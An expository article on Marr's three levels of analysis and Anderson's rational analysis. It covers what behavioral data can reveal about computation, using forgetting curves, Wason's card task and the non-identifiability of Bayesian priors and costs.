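# Levels of analysis and what behavior can reveal about computation

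## Marr's three levels

Levels of analysis are different ways of explaining the same information-processing system, such as a brain or a computer program. The best-known scheme comes from the British neuroscientist David Marr. In *Vision*, published after his death, Marr (1982) argued that fully understanding such a system requires answering three questions: what problem it solves and why that one, what steps it takes to solve the problem and what symbols those steps work on, and what physical parts carry out the steps. Cognitive scientists call these the computational, algorithmic and implementation levels.

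Marr came to the scheme out of disappointment with explanations based on nerve cells. By the 1940s physiologists could record from single nerve cells. In 1953 Horace Barlow described cells in the frog's retina that fire at small, dark, moving discs, and by 1972 others had found cells in the cortex that seemed to respond to hands. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of the book, Marr imagined an extreme case, a cell that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother. Finding it would show that the cell exists, but not why a brain should have one or how to build one from the outputs of other cells, so it would not help anyone program a machine that recognizes grandmothers. His own early theory of the cerebellum had the same defect, because even if it was correct, it gave no guidance on how to make a mechanical arm move. Marr thought that both the recordings and his theory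 lacked an analysis of the task.

### The cash register

Marr's example is a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the register does addition, which maps a pair of numbers to a single number, such as (3, 4) to 7. The properties of addition don't depend on whether the numbers are written in Arabic, Roman or binary numerals, or on the procedure used to add them.

That is the "what". There remains the matter of why a register should add prices and not, say, multiply them. Marr found the answer in what shoppers already regard as a fair bill, which he put as four constraints:

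- Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing together with something costs the same as the something alone: *a* + 0 = *a*.
- The order in which the goods reach the cashier makes no difference: *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*.
- Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately makes no difference: (*a* + *b*) + *c* = *a* + (*b* + *c*).
- Buying an item and then returning it for a refund leaves the shopper having spent nothing: *a* + (−*a*) = 0.

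Multiplication fails at once, since a single free item would bring the whole bill down to zero.

Many operations besides addition meet these conditions, so Marr went too far in calling it a mathematical theorem that they define addition. They are the conditions for a commutative, or abelian, group (nLab, *abelian group*). The rule "cube the prices, add the cubes, take the cube root" satisfies all four constraints, yet it charges about $4.50 for a three-dollar item and a four-dollar item together. A register that rolls over to zero at $1,000 satisfies them too. Marr's argument works if we add the constraint that *n* one-cent sweets cost *n* cents, because a pile of *m* sweets and a pile of *n* sweets must then cost *m* + *n* cents together. With that addition, facts about buying and selling still determine the function, as Marr reasoned.

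At the algorithmic level, a designer has to choose how the register gets from the prices to the total. This requires a representation, which is a formal scheme for writing things down. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Each scheme makes some information explicit and other information harder to see. For example, a power of ten is obvious in Arabic numerals, and a power of two is obvious in binary. The designer also has to choose an algorithm, the steps that lead from input to output. Most registers use the method taught in school, adding the rightmost digits first and carrying when a column exceeds nine.

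That algorithm would be useless for Roman numerals, so the choice of steps depends on the choice of symbols. But the symbols do not fully determine the steps. Even carrying can be done in more than one way. *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* (2025) identifies, for a given base, carry functions that are functionally equivalent but differ in structure. Among algorithms that give the same answers, a designer may prefer one that is faster, tolerates slight errors in the data, or does many operations at once.

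The implementation level concerns the physical device. Gears and transistors can both run the schoolroom algorithm, and a child with a pencil may be using it too. Marr's favorite case was a tic-tac-toe machine that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built out of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set. It ran the standard algorithm that cannot lose.

### The "what" and the "why"

Marr's computational level covers both what a system computes and why. An input-output function, which pairs every possible input with an output, captures only the "what". For the register, this function would be an enormous table with a row for every pair of prices. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI systems, treats Marr's top level roughly as such a function and matches it with behavior. In *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*,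 Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) complain that most commentators have taken up only the "what". On their reading, the "why" refers to facts about a system's environment that make one function, and not another, right for the task.

Their example is the neural integrator, a network in the brainstem that helps to point the eyes. Its inputs encode the velocity of the eye and its outputs encode the eye's position. What the network computes is integration, in the sense of the calculus. If *v* is velocity and *E* is position, then

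*E*(*t*) = *E*(0) + ∫₀ᵗ *v*(*s*) d*s*.

The network integrates its inputs because the distance an eye travels is the integral of its velocity over time. A network that factorized its inputs would leave the eyes pointing in the wrong direction. The pairing of inputs with outputs does not by itself supply this reason, which lies in the relation between a moving eye's velocity and its position.

In *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, Shagrir and Bechtel discuss a sharper example from vision, the problem of matching the images in the two eyes. Suppose each eye receives four dots. Any left dot might belong with any right dot, so there are sixteen possible pairs, of which only four are correct. Marr and his collaborator Tomaso Poggio proposed that the visual system computes a pairing that obeys two rules. Each dot has at most one partner (uniqueness), and the offset between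 partners, which the brain uses to judge depth, varies smoothly almost everywhere (continuity). Facts about the physical world, rather than anything in the two images, justify these rules. A point on a surface can be in only one place at a time, and matter comes in cohesive objects whose surfaces are mostly smooth. Shagrir and Bechtel then imagine a world of spiky objects, where depth jumps almost everywhere. Even if a visual system there computed the same function, we would have no reason to expect its pairs to be correct.

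The philosopher Frances Egan reads Marr differently. She takes the computational level to be purely mathematical, so that it makes no difference to the theory whether the numbers stand for light or for anything else. The text gives her some support, since Marr was content to specify what the retina does by a formula that blurs the image and then takes its second derivative. But Shagrir and Bechtel point out that he also wrote that nobody has the right to call the results of such a formula "edges" without saying why. The justification is that sharp changes in reflected light tend to fall along the boundaries of objects, so the environmental reading fits Marr's words better. Shagrir and Bechtel add their own proposal, that a function suits its task because it mirrors a relation in the world. They concede that Marr never discussed this explicitly, and one can accept the role of the environment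 without it.

If a computational-level account depends on a system's environment, two systems could have the same input-output function and still need different accounts at that level. An observer with a complete table of inputs and outputs would still have to look at the system's environment to learn what the function is for.

### From four levels to three

Two early versions of Marr's framework had four levels: Marr and Poggio's memo *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (May 1976) and Marr's working paper *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (August 1976). The top level was the theory of the computation, and the second was the algorithm. The third consisted of mechanisms, such as adders, multipliers and memories, and the fourth consisted of the basic components that make them up, such as transistors, neurons and synapses.

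The working paper's example was the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into waves of different frequencies. Its mathematics is the same however one computes it, but the choice of algorithm depends on the hardware. An engineer with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers will use the fast Fourier transform, which is a serial algorithm, while an engineer with a laser and photographic plates will use a parallel, optical one.

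By 1981 the four levels had become three. In *Marr's Approach to Vision*, Poggio (1981) listed computational theory, algorithm and implementation, and added that the divisions between them are not strict. He credited Herbert Simon and especially Leon Harmon with a similar point of view. *Vision* has the same three levels, with the earlier levels for mechanisms and components combined into one.

Replacing behavior with computation at the top of the scheme had larger consequences. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, Poggio (2012) recalls that his discussions with Marr started from an earlier paper on the fly's visual system, which he had written with the biologist Werner Reichardt. That paper distinguished cells and circuits, algorithms and, at the top, the behavior of the organism. Marr insisted on putting computation at the top instead, and Poggio thinks he was right. In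 the resulting scheme, behavior is something that an explanation at any level might help to account for, rather than a level of its own.

### Loose coupling

Marr held that the three levels constrain one another, but only loosely, so a wide choice remains at each level. An algorithm has to suit both the function and the hardware. In a brain, for example, connections outnumber nerve cells by about ten thousand to one, but the digital computers of Marr's day had about as many connections as logic gates, which often made it better to do operations one after another.

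*Vision* ends with an imaginary conversation in which an objector asks whether the levels are really independent, and Marr replies "Not really". He thought the computational theory was the most independent of the three, because the task alone determines it. The objector then suggests that one theory of a process might be much better than another, but nerve cells might have no easy way of running the better one. Marr conceded that this could happen, and thought it probably had happened in the way people judge the shape of a surface from its shading. A computer can solve the exact equations in simple cases, while human vision may rely on simplistic assumptions that are often false. If the hardware can determine which of two functions a brain computes, a theorist who has worked out the ideal solution to a task does not yet know what the brain does.

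Bechtel and Shagrir distinguish Marr's levels of analysis from levels of organization, on which a whole stands above its parts. The word "level" also makes it easy to confuse Marr's levels with a ranking by size, with the whole brain at the top and molecules at the bottom. *Levels and kinds of explanation*, an article on neuropsychiatry, likewise presents Marr's levels as three kinds of question. All three can be asked about the same piece of tissue. For example, the integrator for horizontal eye movements appears to lie in two brainstem nuclei, and one can ask what those nuclei compute and why, how they encode velocity and position, and which neurons excite or inhibit which.

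Because the levels are only loosely coupled, some phenomena can be explained at only one or two of them, and Marr thought that researchers often looked for the explanation at the wrong level. He attributed the afterimage people see after staring at a light bulb mainly to the physical mechanisms of vision. He gave the same kind of explanation for why a suitable mixture of three primary colors will match any color, which is chiefly because people have three types of cone, the receptor cells for color.

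The Necker cube is a line drawing of a transparent cube that seems to flip between two orientations as one looks at it. Part of the explanation must be a network of neurons with two stable states. But few people would be satisfied with an account that didn't mention that the flat drawing fits two equally plausible solid shapes. That fact concerns the problem vision has to solve, which is to recover depth from a two-dimensional image.

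### What can behavior inform?

Behavior can also provide evidence about physiology, as later research on afterimages shows. For decades researchers disagreed about whether colored afterimages arise in the cones, in neurons further along that compare the signals of different cones, or in the cortex. Witzel (2025), in *The non-opponent nature of colour afterimages*, traced them to the cones without recording from cells. In one experiment, 52 people looked at a colored display for 30 seconds and then picked the closest match to the afterimage from nine colors. In another, ten people adjusted the color of a disc until it matched the afterimages of 72 different hues. If the comparing neurons were responsible, each afterimage should have had the hue directly opposite the original. Instead, the matches differed from the opposite hue in the pattern that a model of cone adaptation predicts. Color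 matches alone were enough here because earlier work had produced a short list of candidate mechanisms, each with its own numerical predictions.

The level of an explanation is therefore separate from the kind of evidence for it. Often the only evidence is *behavioral data*, which is anything an observer can record without opening the system: its responses, errors, response times, reports and choices. Any such record is a finite sample of the input-output function. A register that adds two prices below $1,000 has ten billion possible pairs of inputs, and someone who watches the checkout for a day will see a few thousand. If the register rolls over to zero at $1,000, the observer will not discover this until a total reaches that amount.

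More observation would cure that kind of ignorance, but an observer who sees only the totals could never tell whether a register works in decimal throughout or works in binary and converts its results. A feature of a system is *identifiable* if the available kind of data could in principle distinguish it from the alternatives. Totals are enough to identify the rollover but not the internal numerals, which might become identifiable if response times were also recorded.

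With minds, it is much less clear which of the three levels we can learn about from behavior alone. Marr thought that psychophysics, which measures how perception varies with the stimulus, bears most directly on algorithms and representations. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), which applies his scheme to AI, places the analysis of systematic errors at the same level. Other cognitive scientists have argued that behavior mainly reveals the problem a system solves and leaves the steps unclear.

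## The case that behavior mainly reveals the problem being solved

The best-known case for this view comes from John R. Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University who reached it after years of building theories of mental mechanisms. Both at the start and later, he thought that behavior reveals something about algorithms, although his position is commonly summarized as saying that it reveals nothing about them.

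### Steps and the machinery beneath them

Anderson (1987), in *Methodologies for studying human knowledge*, separated questions about mental algorithms, the steps that procedures in the mind take, from questions about their implementation, meaning how fast and how reliably those procedures run. He used "implementation" for mental machinery that a psychologist could describe without mentioning nerve cells, such as whatever determines how quickly a memory becomes available. Marr had used the term for physical parts.

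Anderson thought that behavior could reveal algorithms if psychologists changed what they looked for. Most psychologists look for regularities within a single task, which he thought bear only on speed and reliability. To learn about the steps, a researcher has to vary the task. For example, a pupil who multiplies by repeated addition can work out 3 × 14 but not ½ × ⅓, while a pupil with another method may manage both. Anderson also valued verbal protocols, which are records of people thinking aloud as they solve a problem. He thought the best method was the teaching experiment, in which the researcher varies the instruction and compares what the students learn.

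He was more pessimistic about the mechanisms that implement the steps, where he thought the available methods made further fundamental progress hard. Anderson put this more strongly in *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990). Infinitely many mechanisms compute the same input-output function, so identifying the function does not identify the mechanism. (He had made a similar argument about mental images in 1978.) He concluded that behavioral data "will never tell us what is in the mind at the implementation level". This claim is only about implementation. According to an early review of the book, Anderson held that the problem does not affect his algorithm level.

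The reviewers found it unclear what Anderson meant by that level, and the exemption needs a defense because many algorithms, as well as many mechanisms, can produce the same input-output function. Verbal protocols and variation across tasks are richer evidence than response times on one task, but they are still behavioral data. Anderson's distinction is best read as a matter of degree, since behavior sometimes narrows down the steps considerably but rarely narrows down the mechanism that carries them out.

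### Three assumptions hidden in Marr

Anderson published his own theory of the machinery, ACT*, in 1983. According to the theory, the mind stores facts in a network and skills as if-then rules. He spent several years trying to refute it with studies of students learning high-school mathematics and programming, but did not succeed. Still, he grew dissatisfied with this style of theory, in which psychologists drew on what he called "an infinite grab bag of mechanisms" and almost never asked why the mind should work that way.

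He had read Marr's *Vision* just after sending off the ACT* book. He found its argument compelling, but at first he couldn't see how to apply it to memory or reasoning. What he had missed, he wrote in *The Adaptive Character of Thought*, was a principle that Marr relied on without stating. Studying a problem can teach us about vision only if we assume that

- vision is a solution to that problem,
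- the problem has a largely unique solution, and
- something forced vision to adopt that solution.

For matching the two eyes' images, this means assuming that the visual system's task is to recover depth, that a pair of images usually has one best interpretation, and that adaptive forces produced a system that finds it. If there were several good solutions, even a theorist who understood the problem perfectly would not know which one the brain uses. If adaptive forces had not favored the best solution, the brain might use a worse one, as Marr suspected it does when judging shape from shading.

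After spelling out these assumptions, Anderson saw that they might also hold for memory and reasoning. If they did, a psychologist could predict what people will do from their goals and surroundings, without a theory of what goes on in their heads. He called this the *rational level* of analysis. It corresponds to Marr's computational level, with the added assumption that people behave nearly optimally. In *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis* (1988), Anderson treated that assumption as an empirical hypothesis, to be judged by how well theories based on it predict behavior. He did not base it on evolution, because evolution often fails to optimize.

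### The six steps of rational analysis

*Rational analysis* is the method of predicting behavior in this way. Anderson set it out in six steps:

1. Specify precisely what the goals of the cognitive system are.
2. Build a formal model of the environment to which the system is adapted.
3. Make as few assumptions as possible about the costs of computation.
4. Derive the behavior that would be optimal given steps 1 to 3.
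5. Compare the prediction with the results of experiments.
6. If the prediction is off, revise the assumptions and repeat.

The first three steps make up the theory, and the prediction follows from them. Anderson called such a theory "mechanism-free" and saw a further advantage in this, because researchers can check a claim about the environment independently by measuring the environment. *Is human cognition adaptive?* (Anderson, 1991) applies the method to memory, categorization, causal inference and problem solving. In each case, Anderson assumed that people weigh what they expect to gain from mental effort against how much effort it takes.

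The method let him reinterpret results that psychologists had taken as evidence for mechanisms. One was the fan effect, which had been key to the development of ACT*. People learn sentences such as "The lawyer is in the park" and later have to recognize them. The more facts they have learned about the lawyer, the longer they take to recognize any one of them. ACT* explained this by a fixed amount of activation that spreads from the idea of the lawyer and divides among the paths leading from it, so that more paths leave less for each. Anderson pointed out that if someone has learned *n* facts about the lawyer, a mention of the lawyer makes each one relevant with a probability of about 1/*n*. A well-designed memory would therefore give each fact less priority as *n* grows. In a 1976 experiment, he had separated the two quantities by testing some facts more often than others, and recognition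 time depended on the probability rather than the number of facts. Spreading activation might still be how the mind keeps track of the probabilities, but he thought the explanation for the effect lay in the environment.

### Forgetting

Memory is the best-developed example. Suppose its goal is to supply the facts a person needs at the moment. It holds a vast number of items and cannot make all of them available at once. Let *p* be the probability that a given item is needed now, *G* the gain from retrieving a needed item, and *C* the cost of considering one. The best policy is to consider items in order of *p* and to stop when

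*pG* < *C*.

If the benefit of a successful retrieval is twenty times the effort of checking an item, for example, the search should stop at items with less than a 5% chance of being needed. Those items are effectively forgotten.

The hard part is step 2, which here means finding out how *p* depends on an item's past use, because nobody can follow people around and note each time they need a fact. Anderson first borrowed a mathematical model of how often readers take out library books. Anderson and Schooler, in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991), replaced this analogy with measurements, using the words in 730 days of *New York Times* headlines, the words in recorded speech to children, and the senders of nearly five years of Anderson's e-mail. Each time a word or name appears, someone has to remember something about it. A reader who sees "Qaddafi" in a headline, for instance,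 has to recall who that is to decide whether to read on.

For the headlines, they looked at stretches of 100 days and asked what predicted whether a word would appear on day 101. One predictor was the time since the word last appeared. On their fitted line, a word from yesterday's headlines had about a 12% chance of appearing today, and a word last seen ten days ago had less than a 3% chance. The odds fell as a power function of the delay, so each doubling of the delay multiplied the odds by the same factor. The odds were proportional to *T*^−0.73 for the headlines, *T*^−0.77 for speech to children and *T*^−0.83 for the e-mail, where *T* is the delay. An exponential curve, on which the odds would fall by the same fraction every day, did not fit any of the three.

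The human data came from Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 published the first measurements of forgetting. He learned lists of nonsense syllables, waited between 20 minutes and 31 days, and recorded how much effort he saved when he learned them again. Anderson and Schooler found that his results also follow a power function closely:

savings (%) = 47.56 × *T*^−0.126, with *T* in hours.

This gives about 32% after a day and 21% after a month. Each doubling of the delay reduces the remaining savings by about 8%. Many psychologists had expected an exponential curve, like that of radioactive decay, so the agreement in form was not guaranteed.

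However, the exponents differ greatly, at 0.126 for Ebbinghaus and 0.73 or more for the environment. Anderson and Schooler explained the gap by supposing that memory considers items in order of their odds, so the time to reach an item depends on how many others have higher odds. Suppose the number of items with odds *q* is proportional to *q*^−*k*, a pattern common in data such as word frequencies. If an item's odds fall as *T*^−*c*, its retrieval time then grows as *T*^(*c*(*k*−1)). This is another power function, but its exponent depends on *k*. A similar argument covers the odds of recalling the item at all. The theory therefore predicts the shape of the forgetting curve but not its steepness.

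Memory matched the environment in two more ways. People remember an item better the more often they have practiced it, and the chance that a word would appear in the headlines rose in proportion to the number of days on which it had appeared before. The second match was with the spacing effect. People who study an item twice do better on a test soon afterward if the two sessions were close together, but better on a much later test if the sessions were far apart. Anderson and Schooler found the same reversal in headline words that had appeared exactly twice in 100 days, and also in the speech and the e-mail. A name that appeared twice in one week and then vanished probably belonged to a passing story, whereas a name that appeared twice, two months apart, is likely to appear again.

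### What a match supports

Suppose that memory's function is to supply what people need, that the need for an item declines with disuse as it does in the headlines, that considering an item takes effort, and that people retrieve items about as well as these facts allow. Then forgetting should roughly follow a power function, and it does. This match supports the four assumptions jointly, and supports them more strongly if rival theories would not have predicted it. Anderson and Schooler argued that no existing theory of memory mechanisms, including Anderson's own, accounted for the actual forms of the practice, delay and spacing effects.

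The four assumptions do not specify how retrieval works. The stopping rule seems to describe a search through memories one at a time, but Anderson and Schooler noted that a parallel process could achieve the same result by giving more resources to memories more likely to be needed. They preferred the parallel version, but said their analysis did not commit them to either. So the evidence supports a claim about the problem memory solves, but does not establish the mechanism.

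Critics doubted that the optimality assumption explained Anderson's results. Reviewers of *The Adaptive Character of Thought* pointed out that the basic library model predicts exponential curves, and that Anderson got approximate power functions only by carefully tuning an extended version. The measurements of headlines, speech and e-mail largely answer this objection, because the power functions appear in the data without any model. But the measurements do not help predict how steep the curve should be. According to OECS, an open encyclopedia of cognitive science, these early collections were too small to yield quantitative predictions for memory experiments.

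In *The environmental basis of memory* (2023), Anderson, Schooler and their co-authors examined the words in tweets from popular sources and in comments on popular Reddit forums. None of the mathematical models of memory they tried predicted the patterns well. Their new model, based on the earlier environmental theory, better predicted both these patterns and the results of a wide range of recall experiments. An important variable in the model is an item's range, the span of time over which the item occurs. They discovered its importance by looking at the words, so studying the environment improved a theory of memory.

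The reviewers had another objection, which is harder to answer. Step 3 requires assumptions about the resources computation uses and the limits on it, and these are assumptions about what is inside the head. If we cannot determine the mechanisms from behavior, it is unclear how we could determine their limits from it. This difficulty arose in later work on memory. *Ten years of the rational analysis of cognition* (Chater and Oaksford, 1999) describes an experiment in which Schooler varied the delay before people recalled a word and the cues they had to help them. The effects of delay and cues combined broadly as the rational analysis predicted, but delay mattered more, relative to the cues, than it should have in an optimal system. Schooler attributed the discrepancy to the mechanisms of retrieval. Anderson later combined the rational and mechanistic approaches in ACT-R, a successor to ACT*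 whose memory mechanism is based on the rational analysis.

### From a finite record to a function

Anderson's argument against inferring mechanisms starts from a known input-output function. But a record of behavior is only a sample of that function, and an enormous number of other functions can fit the same sample. Suppose a technician tests an adding machine that accepts two whole numbers from 0 to 999, and it gives the right sum for all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. For each of the 990,000 untested pairs, the machine might print any total from 0 to 1,998. The number of functions that fit the tests is therefore 1,999 to the power of 990,000, a number with more than three million digits. One of these functions is addition, and another adds correctly when both numbers are below 100 but otherwise gives the answer 5.

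A technician could test all million pairs of numbers. But no one could test every pair on a person who can add numbers of any length, so no finite set of correct sums rules out every alternative to addition.

Still, the technician can reasonably guess that the machine adds, because somebody designed it for a purpose, and a machine that printed 5 for large sums would have been returned as faulty. Anderson's rational analysis uses similar reasoning to help identify a function from a limited record: if a system is well adapted to a task, an observer can use the task to infer behavior that nobody has recorded.

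However, it helps only with sums the machine has been adapted to handle. If no customer ever enters a number above 99, the record contains no such sums, and there may have been no pressure on the machine to handle them correctly. The technician could then learn more by opening the machine. Finding the same carrying circuit behind every column would be good evidence of how it handles sums that nobody has tried. Knowledge of the mechanism can thus be evidence about the function, whereas Anderson proposed to work from the function to the mechanism.

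Forgetting curves have the same gap. Ebbinghaus tested no delay shorter than 20 minutes. At delays under about ten seconds, the power function that fits his data gives savings of more than 100%, which is impossible. Anderson and Schooler knew that power functions break down near the top of such a scale, and claimed only that these functions are remarkably good approximations.

Researchers also dispute whether individual people's forgetting follows the curve. Chater and Oaksford report the objection that averaging can produce a power law that no individual follows. If everyone forgets exponentially, some people quickly and others slowly, the average drops fast at first because the quick forgetters are losing a great deal. Later it drops slowly because only the slow forgetters have much left to lose. The average can then look like a power function. Other researchers replied that individual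 curves follow power laws too, and the question was still controversial in 1999. If the averaging explanation is right, the agreement with the headlines is weaker evidence about any one person's memory.

### The mind or its environment?

In *How could a rational analysis model explain?*, the philosopher Samuli Reijula questions whether we learn much about people when their behavior matches the optimum. A rational analysis shows which behavior would be best in a given environment, and Reijula argues that this is often knowledge of the environment's *affordances*, the opportunities it offers an agent. For example, the pattern in the headlines is a fact about newspapers. It would determine the best policy for a human reader, a search engine or a librarian, even if none of them followed it. To explain human behavior, the theorist must also show that people's behavior depends on the environment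 in the way the optimum does. One match in one environment is weak evidence for that, and Anderson and Schooler admitted that a skeptic could attribute theirs to an accidental correlation.

According to Reijula, better evidence would be a fit between behavior and the optimum across many different environments. Rational analysts had rarely collected such evidence, but some existed for memory. Chater and Oaksford describe experiments by R. B. Anderson and colleagues in which people memorized strings of digits and held them for between 1 and 16 seconds. Only some trials ended in a test, and the test became more likely as time passed in some conditions and less likely in others. The forgetting curves shifted to reflect these probabilities, although not exactly. This result is much harder to dismiss as a coincidence, because forgetting changed when the researchers changed the environment. But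 it does not show which mental process changed, since people who expect a late test may simply rehearse the digits for longer.

A deeper difficulty is the assumption that the best solution is largely unique. Chater and Oaksford, who advocate rational analysis, illustrate the difficulty with the traveling-salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a set of towns. Many routes are often almost as short as the best one, and they may visit the towns in a completely different order. A salesman whose route is nearly the shortest may therefore behave nothing like the optimal salesman, and this mismatch between actual and optimal behavior would not show that the theorist had the wrong problem. Chater and Oaksford think that many areas of cognition, including several they review, do not have this difficulty in practice.

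The theorist also has to know the goal. In a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with an A has a 2 on its back. The logical answer is A and 7, because only an A paired with a number other than 2 would break the rule. In the results Chater and Oaksford cite, 4% of people chose A and 7, while 46% chose A and 2.

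Chater and Oaksford argue that the popular choice is close to optimal. On their analysis, people want to learn as much as possible about whether the letter and the number go together, and they assume that most properties are rare, as they are in daily life. To test whether falling saucepans clang, it makes sense to investigate a clang, but not to check for fallen saucepans whenever the kitchen is quiet. The analysis also predicts that people will choose differently when the properties are common, and Chater and Oaksford cite experiments in which people did. Reijula considers the results inconclusive and asks how Chater and Oaksford would answer someone who insists that the goal is to falsify the rule, and who therefore sees the same choices as a well-known mistake.

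Some critics go further and argue that a theorist who has enough freedom to choose the goals and environment can make almost any behavior look optimal. Chater and Oaksford included a milder form of this worry in their open questions. Anderson had turned to rational analysis partly because too many algorithms fit the same data, and Chater and Oaksford asked whether too many rational analyses might fit it too.

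## How different beliefs and goals can predict the same choices

The answer to Chater and Oaksford's question is yes for one large family of theories, in which people choose the best action given their uncertain beliefs. In these theories, behavior depends on both what people believe and what they care about, and a difference in one can exactly cancel the effect of a difference in the other. Behavior may therefore not be enough to identify the right theory even at the computational level, where it seemed most informative.

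### Beliefs, evidence and stakes

The theories rest on Bayesian decision theory, which *Bayesianism* (Rescorla, 2024) describes as a mathematical model of reasoning and decision-making under uncertainty. For example, a doctor may have a patient with one of two infections, A or B. The doctor can give only one drug, and each drug works against only one of the infections.

Before seeing any test results, the doctor gives each infection some probability, perhaps based on how common it is. This is the *prior*. The *likelihood* is the probability of getting a particular test result, *e*, if the patient has A, or if the patient has B. Bayes' rule combines the two:

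*P*(A | *e*) / *P*(B | *e*) = [*P*(A) / *P*(B)] × [*P*(*e* | A) / *P*(*e* | B)].

If A is four times as common as B, and the test result is twice as likely with B as with A, the odds are now 4 × ½, or 2 to 1 in favor of A.

The doctor also needs a *cost function*, a rule stating how bad each error is. Let *C*(A) be the harm from leaving infection A untreated and *C*(B) the harm from leaving B untreated, and suppose that the right drug does no harm. The expected cost of giving drug B is then *P*(A | *e*) × *C*(A), and the expected cost of giving drug A is *P*(B | *e*) × *C*(B). Choosing the smaller of these, and using Bayes' rule, the doctor should give drug B if

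*P*(*e* | B) / *P*(*e* | A) > [*P*(A) × *C*(A)] / [*P*(B) × *C*(B)].

The left side measures how strongly the evidence favors B. The right side is the threshold that the left side has to exceed, and it depends on the prior and the stakes only through their product.

One doctor, Khan, thinks A is four times as common as B and equally harmful if untreated. Another, Lund, thinks the two are equally common but that A is four times as harmful if untreated. Khan's threshold is 4 × 1 and Lund's is 1 × 4, so both switch to drug B when the evidence favors B by more than 4 to 1.

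Suppose a test result favors B by 3 to 1. Khan now gives A a probability of 4/7, or about 57%, and treats for A as the likelier infection. Lund gives A a probability of 25% but considers missing A four times as bad as missing B. The expected harm is therefore 0.25 × 4 = 1 for missing A and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 for missing B, so Lund also treats for A, despite thinking the patient probably has B.

Both doctors have the same input-output function, so an observer could watch them respond to every possible test result and never find a difference. The observer is worse off than the technician with the adding machine, who could have learned more by testing more pairs of numbers.

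The problem isn't peculiar to two infections. With any number of possible states of the world, an agent ranks each action *a* by the sum, over all states *s*, of

*P*(*s*) × *P*(*e* | *s*) × *U*(*a*, *s*),

where *U* is utility. Multiply the prior probability of any state by some positive number, divide the utilities in that state by the same number, and every term stays as it was. (The new priors may need rescaling to add up to one, but that changes the totals for all actions in the same proportion.) For instance, a doctor who thought B four times as common as A, and untreated A sixteen times as harmful, would also have a threshold of 4. Anyone who tries to infer an AI system's reward from its actions alone faces the same freedom.

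Anderson's assumption of near-optimal adaptation doesn't remove the ambiguity. Suppose hospital records show that A really is four times as common and no more harmful. An observer who assumed that doctors are well adapted to their environment would conclude that both Khan and Lund hold Khan's views. But Lund's two mistakes cancel out, so Lund's patients do just as well as Khan's, and rewarding good decisions would never correct either mistake.

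### The charge that Bayesian models can fit anything

Critics of Bayesian psychology see this freedom as a reason to distrust its successes. In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, Jones and Love (2011) called the models "significantly unconstrained" and complained that modelers made little use of evidence about mental processes, generally did not measure the environments they assumed, and rarely compared several Bayesian models of the same task. A year later, the psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued that modelers could alter priors, likelihoods and costs after seeing the data, until almost any behavior counted as optimal. Being free to choose the likelihood lets a modeler explain many more choices as optimal. If Khan once gave drug A when the evidence favored B by 10 to 1, a modeler could still call the choice optimal by supposing that Khan distrusts the test.

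Crupi and Calzavarini (2023), in *Critique of pure Bayesian cognitive science*, find this pattern in the Bayesian account of Wason's card puzzle, which relies on the assumption that the properties in the rule are rare. In the version they discuss, the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and a typical model sets the probability of a vowel at 0.22 and of an even number at 0.27. The first figure is reasonable, since 5 of the 26 letters are vowels, but the second is too low, since half of all whole numbers are even.

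According to Crupi and Calzavarini, modelers arrived at the rarity assumption partly by looking at which cards people chose. The model therefore *accommodates* the choices, which gives it much less support than if it had predicted them in advance. Crupi and Calzavarini accept rational analysis as a way of building theories, but they object when a researcher finds that a Bayesian model and a rival fit the data equally well and then prefers the Bayesian one because it portrays people as rational. In their view, the fact that people ought to reason in some way is not evidence that they do. Appealing to rationality wouldn't help distinguish between Khan and Lund anyway, since each chooses rationally given their own beliefs and goals.

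Some defenders of Bayesian models reply that Bayesian inference is a framework for explaining why people think as they do, rather than a falsifiable hypothesis about algorithms. Xue and Rahnev, in *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*, trace this reply to Griffiths and colleagues, who were answering Bowers and Davis. The reply describes the framework fairly, but it means that particular models need their own evidence, because each specifies a prior, a likelihood and a cost function, any of which could be wrong.

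A better reply is to measure or set some of the model's ingredients independently. *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception* (Hahn, Wang and Wei, 2026) lists several ways researchers have done this. Some measured how well people can tell similar stimuli apart, which constrains the likelihood. Others measured how often stimuli occur in natural surroundings and used that as the prior, and still others imposed a cost function in the experiment. The experiments on Wason's puzzle in which people chose differently when the properties were common are also evidence of this better kind, because the experimenters varied what the original model had assumed.

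Transfer to a new task is an even stricter test. If Khan believes that A is four times as common, that belief should carry over to decisions where the harm to patients doesn't matter. In a small bet at even odds on which infection the next patient will have, Khan should choose A and Lund should be indifferent. If a modeler has to change the prior to fit the bet, there is good reason to doubt the original one.

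### Prior-cost metamers

Unlike Khan and Lund, a person may choose well without having a separate prior and cost function. A third doctor, Moreau, might have learned by trial and error to give drug B only when the evidence favors B by more than 4 to 1. Moreau would then make exactly the same choices as Khan and Lund.

*Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers* (Sohn and Jazayeri, 2021) introduces a test for this. In color science, metamers are physically different lights that look the same. Prior-cost metamers are different pairs of prior and cost function that have the same optimal policy, such as the two pairs that describe Khan and Lund. The experimenter switches people from one pair to its metamer and checks whether their behavior changes.

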